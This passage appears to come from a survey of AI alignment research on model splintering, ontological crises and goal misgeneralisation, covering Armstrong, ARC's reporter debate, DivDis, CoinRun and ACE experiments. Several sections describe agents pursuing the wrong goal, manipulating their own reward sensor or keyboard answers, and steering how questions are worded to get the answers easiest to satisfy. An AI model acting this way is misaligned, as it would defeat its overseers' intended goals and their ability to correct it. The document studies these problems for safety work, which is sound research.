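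Schloeder's *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* tests the two views against the history of isotopes. In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy reported that some products of radioactive decay were chemically inseparable from known elements but had different weights. One was Radium G, now called lead-206. Its calculated atomic weight was 206.0, while the official figure for lead was 207.1. Soddy was willing to call it lead, but his colleague Alexander Russell thought it was a different element that chemists couldn't separate from lead.

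Schloeder finds no sign in publications of the time that anyone argued about what "lead" really meant. Chemists used both ways of speaking for about a decade, until it became standard to say that one element can have several isotopes. If the word had always referred to everything with 82 protons, choosing Russell's description would have meant ignoring a fact for convenience. Schloeder thinks no such fact existed and chemists simply made a choice.

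This is only one episode, and chemists were more worried about it than Schloeder's account suggests. Kasimir Fajans thought that the periodic system might not survive the discovery, and others wanted to enlarge the table to hold the isotopes as new elements. But they were arguing about which classification would work, so the old word may still have left the matter open. *What is a chemical element?* (2017) still disputes the result, arguing that different isotopes belong to different elements and that chemists should replace the periodic table of elements with one of isotopes.

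LaPorte also argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* that scientists often refine a word's meaning when they seem to discover what it applies to, but he attributes this to the word's vagueness. On his account, chemists made the vague word "water" more precise when they classified heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, as a kind of water, rather than discovering that it was one. Massimi (2012) challenges this account in *Dwatery ocean*.

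Schloeder objects that open texture doesn't have to involve vagueness. No series of borderline cases leads from mothers to non-mothers, or from ordinary lead to Radium G. The distinction matters for goals too. If "red" is vague, a designer can choose how red a cube must be to count. A threshold wouldn't help with "mother", because the designer has to decide which of two relationships matters.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise that Hartry Field proposed in 1973. Field argued that when Newtonians talked about mass, they partially referred to both of the quantities that relativity distinguishes, proper mass and relativistic mass. What they said was true if it held for both. An agent could likewise be confident that an outcome was good if it was good on both readings of its goal, but it would have no verdict where the readings disagreed. Schloeder thinks even this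 compromise is too definite, because it makes "neither true nor false" the correct verdict on the claim that Radium G is lead, when chemists were equally free to call it lead.

The purpose behind a word may matter more to an agent than the word. Mammals die when heavy water replaces about half of the water in their bodies, so an agent that supplies a town with drinking water should avoid heavy water, whether or not chemists were right to call it water. If the agent only has to fill a ballast tank, heavy water would work. The agent can decide both cases if it knows the purpose, but the purpose can also be unclear.

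### Unexpressed and underdefined preferences

Armstrong's 2020 account of splintering separates two reasons why an agent may not know what people want. They may have a real preference that they haven't expressed in enough detail, or their preference may be fundamentally underdefined. An example of the first is a robot that is supposed to put one Lego block on top of another but flips the block over instead. Anyone watching can see the mistake, and more feedback would have revealed the preference. When a preference is underdefined, more feedback isn't enough, and the agent needs a way to resolve the ambiguity.

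Armstrong asks how badly things would have gone if Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. The word has since covered reputation, chastity, personal integrity, vengeance and the right to go first, though members of an honour culture would probably have felt that honour was one well-defined thing. Armstrong says that telling Homer to adopt our concepts instead would not help, because ours will splinter too.

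Armstrong expects this to happen to happiness. The happy people we know tend to have friends, good health, some freedom and a sense of who they are. A future AI system could create beings with some of these features but not others. Armstrong is confident that a happy being needn't be made of carbon compounds, and that a statue of a happy person shouldn't count as happy. But he says the question of whether someone without a sense of identity could be happy has no answer. People will have to choose whether to call such a being happy.

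This goes further than his evidence. A moral realist, who believes that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, could say that the question about happiness has an answer we haven't found. Armstrong replies that realists hope to discover a complete moral system and non-realists hope to construct one, but neither has one that a programmer could use today. That is a good reason not to design an AI system that depends on having the answer, but it doesn't show that no answer exists.

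On AXRP, Armstrong said that human values have no "true essence" for an AI system to find. He was fairly hopeful about this, because it means many different continuations could be acceptable, whereas missing a hidden ideal would count as failure. One of his favourite examples is the declaration that "all men are created equal", which its writers did not intend as an argument for votes for women. He sees a fairly direct path from the declaration to votes for women and regards it as a successful extension of a moral idea.

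Armstrong also thinks that if people discarded the concept of legal equality and built another from the same feelings about fairness, they might end up with something quite different. Legal equality captures only a small part of those feelings, which are numerous and inconsistent. On this view, it can be a good continuation of them without being the only correct one.

Some trade-offs are underdefined even in familiar circumstances. Armstrong says that most people have never worked out how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, and that they could settle on several answers. But few of those answers would lead to a world without art or a world without people, so an underdefined preference can still rule out many outcomes.

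It may be hard to tell from a person's answers which kind of preference they have. People asked about the Lego block should give the same answer however the question is worded. But Armstrong notes that equality can be made to favour almost any behaviour, depending on how the story is told. When answers depend this much on presentation, asking the question partly creates the preference it was meant to reveal. An agent that chose its own wording could then get whichever answer was easiest to satisfy and record it as a preference people already had.

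### Could a machine find the boundary?

A debate about *automated ontology identification* starts from the opposite assumption, that a question can have a correct answer in every relevant case. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, prompted the debate by asking how to get an AI system to report truthfully what it knows. In the usual example, people want to know whether a complicated plan will leave a diamond in its vault. They would judge the plan themselves, so the system would apparently need to learn their concepts but not their values.

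*Implications of automated ontology identification* considers a procedure that receives a predictive model and a set of easy cases, which people have labelled correctly. The procedure builds a *reporter*, a program that answers a yes-or-no question by examining the model's internal calculations. The reporter has to meet two conditions:

- *Safety*: It never answers yes when the correct answer is no.
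- *Generalisation*: It answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

Together, these demands allow the procedure to use its own answers as new labels. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 cases and the reporter correctly answers yes on one more. That case can be added to the labels, and the procedure can run again with 1,001. Errors don't build up, because the reporter's yes answers are never wrong. If someone can always find a model with suitable internal calculations, the process can stop only when every case whose correct answer is yes has been labelled. The combined reporters would then answer every case correctly, including cases far stranger than any that people had labelled.

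The article questions this because people's goals affect how they extend even factual concepts. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local licence. The organisers could sensibly have classified the newcomer in several ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. The training labels were supposed to concern only facts, so it is unclear how the procedure could have learned enough about human purposes to make such choices. The article concludes, without a formal proof, that no procedure can meet both conditions using a finite set of easy cases. It also doesn't show that the repeated process would ever reach the end.

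One commenter replies that the argument starts with cases in which the question has an objective answer, which should exclude a diamond ground to dust, but ends with cases in which the question's meaning is in doubt. It is already implausible that suitable models exist for all of these cases, so it isn't surprising that assuming they do has strange consequences.

Another commenter doubts that the boundary has to cover every case. A reporter could answer the easy cases and some hard ones, and label the rest "ambiguous". An agent trying to keep the diamond safe could then choose a plan that gets a clear yes, without ever having to determine whether a diamond that has been taken apart and reassembled is still the same diamond.

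The article's defence is that a reporter needs to understand human values even to know when to stop. Suppose a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its body can't use ordinary food. The same change would leave a diamond as good as the original. Moving or rotating either one does no harm, so a reporter can't tell from the geometry alone which changes are safe.

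In a variation on this example, suppose a vet and an anatomist label the same thousand dogs as healthy or unhealthy, and always agree. By "healthy", the vet means able to live a normal life, while the anatomist means having organs that work. They disagree about the mirror-image dog, which only the anatomist would call healthy. A procedure given only the labels must produce the same reporter for both, and if that reporter classifies the mirror-image dog as healthy, it violates the safety condition for the vet. To be safe for both, it can classify a dog as healthy only if the dog is healthy in both senses.

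This supports the commenter who wanted some cases left as ambiguous. A cautious reporter can go beyond its examples without finding a complete boundary, but only as far as the plausible readings agree. Someone still has to decide which readings are plausible, because if every reading that fits the labels were allowed, including strange ones like grue, the reporter could never output "yes" for anything new. That decision depends on human values, as the article suggested.

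### Where the answer is missing

Some continuations are obvious and others require a choice, and both kinds occur whether an ontology is replaced or features come apart:

| | People would readily agree | People would first have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| **The ontology is replaced** | Whether to value warmth once heat is molecular motion | Whether carbon-14 counts as carbon |
| **Features come apart** | Whether a white cat is a cat | Whether someone without a sense of identity can be happy |

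Underdetermination therefore arises in both model splintering and ontological crises. In either case, an agent can abandon the value. The horrified members of Arbital's species gave up on warmth when their physics changed, and many modern readers would sooner drop Homer's honour, which has splintered, than work out which part of it to increase.

The two problems differ in how easily people can put off the choice. Armstrong told AXRP that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is mostly clear, and that the fiercest disputes are about embryos and fetuses, where it isn't. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, human rights would have been harder to apply. He suggests people could sometimes protect a principle by not creating the beings that would undermine it. Nobody has to decide whether a mind without a sense of identity can be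 happy until someone can build one. But a new ontology can raise questions about things people already have. Nearly every diamond contains carbon-13, so an agent that has just learned about neutrons can't value the diamonds in front of it without taking a position on isotopes.

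## Do the same remedies work for both, and what have experiments shown?

A designer who can't stop an agent's model from changing can still prepare the agent for the change. The agent could have a goal about its sensor readings, ask people whenever its goal becomes unclear, choose actions that do well under every interpretation of the goal, or work out several candidate goals from new data and then pick one. Most published experiments test the last approach on splintering.

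### Defining the goal by sensor readings

A goal about sensor readings can still work after an agent adopts a new theory of physics, but only if the hardware stays the same. If an agent's goal is to keep a thermometer's reading at 20, and an engineer replaces the Celsius thermometer with a Fahrenheit one, the agent will chill the room to about −7 °C.

De Blanc's main objection was that the agent may manipulate its reward signal, which is a worry about splintering. On AXRP, Armstrong explained why training can't be relied on to prevent this. Suppose an AI system learns from videos of happy people and its reward depends on those videos. The hypothesis that its goal is to produce such videos will always fit the training data best, because nothing else affected the reward. If 10 of 1,000 videos show actors pretending to be happy, this hypothesis explains all 1,000 rewards, while the hypothesis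 that the goal is to make people happy explains only 990.

Armstrong is still hopeful, because the hypothesis about happy people fits the data far better than one about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. A system with a good model of the world should find it easily, and people could then rule out the hypothesis about videos. He strongly believes this but hasn't proved it. Defining the goal by sensor readings prevents an ontological crisis, but it also commits the agent to the hypothesis about videos. People can then no longer rule that hypothesis out, so one kind of splintering becomes permanent.

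### Asking people

Asking the designer works best when the agent and designer already share a vocabulary, as with the white cats. After an ontological crisis, an agent like Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer may have to find its programmers in its new model before it can ask them anything. The designer could avoid this by having the agent treat any input from a particular keyboard as the answer, so that it needs no concept of a person. But the goal would then depend on a sensor reading again, and an agent that could press the keys could give itself any answer.

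The agent must also ask something people can understand. Pictures are useful because they require few shared concepts. An agent that represented the world as quantum fields could still show its designer two photographs and ask which outcome was better. Photographs wouldn't work for differences people can't see, such as the metal inside a rube.

### Acting cautiously on every reading

An agent that can't ask might look for actions that are reasonably good on every reading of its goal. Armstrong's method is to add the logarithms of the scores, which gives each reading diminishing returns. For example, an agent with 100 units of resources might not know whether its goal is human flourishing or paperclips. If it spends *x* units on flourishing and the rest on paperclips, its total score is log *x* + log(100 − *x*), which is highest when it divides the resources equally. Armstrong considers these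 two goals easy to combine, because the agent can produce more of both.

Armstrong conceded that caution doesn't really work when two readings are directly opposed, as in Filan's example of the bank balance and the blockchain. The logarithms can even do harm there. Suppose the balance *b* can range from £0 to £100, and the two readings score it as *b* and 100 − *b*. The plain sum is always 100, which leaves the agent indifferent, but log *b* + log(100 − *b*) is highest at £50, so an agent that starts with £100 would give away half of it, even though nobody wanted a lower balance.

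Armstrong proposed that the agent ignore reversed readings that no evidence supports. Someone would then have to choose the readings before the agent could be cautious about them.

In an ontological crisis, the agent has no interpretations of its values to compare until it finds a map from the new states to the old. Once it has several maps, it could act cautiously by keeping every map from de Blanc's search that scored nearly as well as the best one and avoiding outcomes that are bad under any of them. This would not protect it from mistakes that all the maps share.

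### Generating several candidate goals

An agent needs a list of candidate goals both to ask which one is intended and to act cautiously. Armstrong's task with double-digit images suggested that unlabelled data could supply this list, because the data show which features can occur without each other in practice. He gave no scores for that task on the AXRP podcast, but other researchers have published results for similar tasks.

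*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method called DivDis. Suppose a classifier is trained on labelled pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, along with unlabelled pictures in which either animal can appear on either background. DivDis uses a neural network with two or more *heads*, which share the same features but give separate answers. The first stage trains each head to label the labelled pictures correctly, and trains the heads to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled pictures. One head may then learn to recognise the animal and another the background. In the second stage, a person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the most accurate head becomes the classifier.

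It wouldn't be enough to make the heads disagree. A head that always gave the opposite answer to another on the unlabelled pictures would disagree with it completely while relying on the same feature. DivDis therefore minimises the *mutual information* between the heads' answers, *a* and *b*:

I = Σ P(*a*, *b*) log( P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) )

This is zero when one answer gives no information about the other and highest when one answer determines the other, whether the heads always agree or always disagree.

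Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. They removed every exception from the labelled pictures, so that the background predicted the type of bird perfectly. They then measured accuracy in the worst group, which is the combination of bird and background that a classifier handles least well:

| Method | Accuracy in the worst group |
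|---|---|
| Two networks trained independently | 34.8% |
| The same, using new labels to choose between them | 36.0% |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4% |

Labels alone barely helped the independent networks, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background. Asking people has the same limitation, since an answer can only select a good candidate if the agent has one. With good candidates, very few answers may be enough. DivDis did better with four labels from the new setting than two rival methods did with 128.

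In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. In the labelled data, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. Standard methods did no better than guessing when the pairings changed, but DivDis scored over 75 per cent, and one label was enough to identify the better head. DivDis also scored 90.4 per cent on images of possible tumours from a hospital that hadn't supplied any of the labelled data, compared with 86.7 per cent for the next best method tested.

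The results were much weaker on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. DivDis scored 55.0 per cent in the worst group, whether or not Lee and colleagues used labels for each group to tune it. A rival method scored 81.1 per cent when tuned with those labels and 40.6 per cent without them.

Success on one of these benchmarks poorly predicts success on others. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares methods on several of them. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and methods that did well on Waterbirds tended to do worse on a third benchmark, NICO++.

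*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) adds a more theoretical reason for caution. It finds that some of the training losses used to make models disagree are inconsistent, meaning that minimising them need not maximise the disagreement. DivDis uses mutual information instead, so the result doesn't apply to it directly.

### Happy faces

Aligned AI turned Armstrong's example of smiling faces and written words into a public test, which it announced in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Faces and words always agree in the labelled images, but the unlabelled images include all four combinations. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expressions and another for the words, without being told which combination each unlabelled image shows. A person could then pick the classifier they wanted by answering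 a single question. The answer would be more useful than an ordinary label because it would identify the goal, not just the right response to one image.

The benchmark varies the *mix rate*, the percentage of unlabelled images in which the face and the word conflict. Low rates are harder but matter more for safety, since an agent should notice the ambiguity before it has met many conflicting cases, ideally after only one. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5 per cent at a mix rate of 10 per cent, but an algorithm can score 75 per cent by mostly random behaviour. For example, if both classifiers read only the word, they will get every word and half the faces right, which averages 75 per cent. The company's score is 70 per cent of the way from there to a perfect one.

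According to the announcement, DivDis works best when the mix rate is around 50 per cent, and its formula suggests why. Suppose happy and sad images are equally common. At a mix rate of 50 per cent, the expression gives no information about the word, so the two correct classifiers have zero mutual information. At 10 per cent, they agree on nine images out of ten and have 0.53 bits of mutual information, so DivDis penalises the pair even though both classifiers are correct.

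A commenter on the announcement suggested a simpler approach: have an algorithm sort the unlabelled images into four clusters, two of which match the labelled images. The algorithm can then assign the other two clusters to "happy" and "sad" in either order, which gives one classifier for faces and one for words. But it could also give both clusters the same label. The resulting classifier would then count an image as happy if it has either a smile or the word "happy", or only if it has both. The benchmark targets only the first two of these four classifiers.

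This supports Armstrong's remark on AXRP that stopping at two models is a human judgment about which features matter. With ten new clusters, there would be 1,024 (2¹⁰) ways to assign them, and choosing one would take ten yes-or-no answers. The commenter also suspected that an algorithm would need more than two classifiers to cover every possible split.

### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal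 misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

Different parts of these agents may have learned different wrong goals. The part of the network that chooses actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimates future reward had also learned to favour a particular location. A designer who examined only one part could have misjudged what the agent would do.

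Varied training helps. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough. But this solution requires the designer to know beforehand that the coin might not always be at the right-hand end.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used *CoinRun* to test a method meant to work without that knowledge. Their standard agent trained for 200 million steps on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. An agent using Aligned AI's method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. From these records, ACE produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for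 getting the coin.

One version of the agent, called "prudent", maximised the average of the two candidates. For the other version, a person looked at a picture typical of each candidate and chose the coin. That agent then practised for 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The experimenters compared both with the standard agent and with a baseline that mostly ran and jumped to the right at random:

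| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

With 50,000 test levels, chance differences between levels would change these scores by less than half a point. The ACE agent also went back for the coin, whereas the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. The prudent agent's score is some of the best evidence for acting cautiously, though the two candidates were easy to combine because neither gave the agent a reason to avoid the coin.

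Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the goal generalisation problem is solvable, but their evidence comes from one game whose goal can plausibly be read in two ways. The best agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. It had also practised on the new kind of level, which the standard agent had not. The paper describes ACE as proprietary, so other researchers can't easily tell which part of the procedure produced the gain. In August 2026, a plan by Armstrong still listed solving the main components of value generalisation as work to be done.

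### Later work on misplaced goals

Adding unusual levels to training may not be enough if they are too rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is somewhere else in only one training maze in 1,000. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 from its average score. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may well produce this mouse.

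Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training the agent to minimise its largest *regret*, where

regret = best possible score on a level − the agent's score

The training process looks for mazes where the agent has high regret and gives it more of them. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, these will include mazes where the cheese has moved. The paper proves that an agent within a small margin of the best by this standard will also be within that margin on any mixture of levels. In experiments, existing regret-based methods reduced misgeneralisation compared with standard training but didn't always prevent it.

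This is a strong result if the designer can supply the right reward when the cheese moves, which the proof assumes. The proof also covers only levels from a space that the designer has specified. The result would therefore help when an agent rarely sees a white cat, but not when the designer doesn't know whether white cats should count. It also doesn't deal with a new ontology.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when an agent's goal changes during training. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned one goal, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects it had not been trained to choose between. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two the agent would choose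 more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing.

Values from the first stage often persisted after the second, even when the second goal didn't involve them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as a shape, the agent valued it more and learned less about the other features of the new goal. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change what the agent ended up valuing. This gives some support to the idea that the order of small changes matters, though the experimenters changed the agents' rewards, not their world models.

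Predicting which feature an agent will rely on remains hard. Brown and Young's agents generally relied more on shape than on colour. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

### Has anyone replaced an agent's ontology?

All these agents and classifiers faced new combinations of features they could already perceive. No published experiment appears to have replaced a trained agent's whole ontology, withheld further reward, and measured whether its original goal survived. The closest theoretical example is De Blanc's corridor, which is a calculation on two very small models rather than a test of a trained agent.

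The closest test on trained agents comes from research on *stitching* neural networks together. A network that plays a video game can be divided into an encoder, which turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a controller, which uses those numbers to choose an action. Networks trained separately may use different numbers for the same scene, so a controller attached to another network's encoder is in much the same position as an agent whose ontology has changed.

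*R3L* (2024) deals with this by giving the encoders a shared set of representations. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) instead maps the representations of one ordinary trained network onto those of another. The controller can then stay as it was, much as de Blanc's translation map lets an agent keep its old utility function. For example, the method can join an encoder trained on a green background to a controller trained to drive slowly.

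Results were worse in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, although the researchers couldn't train R3L models for it. They suggest that even a slight mismatch between the representations could send the spacecraft off course and make it crash. This is a useful warning about translation maps that are only nearly right. But we can't tell from a crash whether the agent has lost its goal or only its skill. The controller contains a way of acting but no separate goal, and networks trained on versions of the same game probably differ much less than classical and quantum physics do.

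*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026) examines the opposite change, where the world works as before but the reward is new. It points out that agents with learned world models usually learn to predict reward while learning their internal representation, which entangles the two. This suggests that replacing the representation could easily destroy what the agent has learned about its goal.

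The paper's solution is to have the model output a few properties that people can understand and to define the reward in terms of them, leaving the rest of the representation unconstrained. This might also help in an ontological crisis, because the old reward could work with any new model that outputs the same properties. This design resembles Holtman's advice to keep certain features fixed, and it has the same weakness, since the properties could stop corresponding to what the designer cares about.

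Some recent agents do revise their ontologies as they go. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system for playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The system keeps a written description of the objects it has inferred and a computer program that predicts what they will do. When a prediction fails, it can rewrite the program, including the parts that identify objects and define the goal. The system raised the efficient-play scores of two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 from 1.5 to 78.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 from 0.5 to 84.3 per cent.

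The system keeps a record of all its observations, actions and rewards and checks each new program against the whole record, so it doesn't need to translate its old goal into the new terms. An agent with such a record could also use it to generate several candidate goals in a new vocabulary. But the games continue to supply rewards, which can correct a mistaken goal after the ontology has changed. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn a goal and an ontology together, but leaves open whether a goal would survive a new ontology without further rewards.

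Researchers could build a more direct test from existing parts. They could train an agent on CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins, so that it learned to seek the coin, and then replace its encoder with one from another network. They would fit the map between the two encoders using only levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then move the coin again and give no further reward. Counting coins, deaths and runs to the far wall separately would show whether the agent had lost its goal or just its ability to play.
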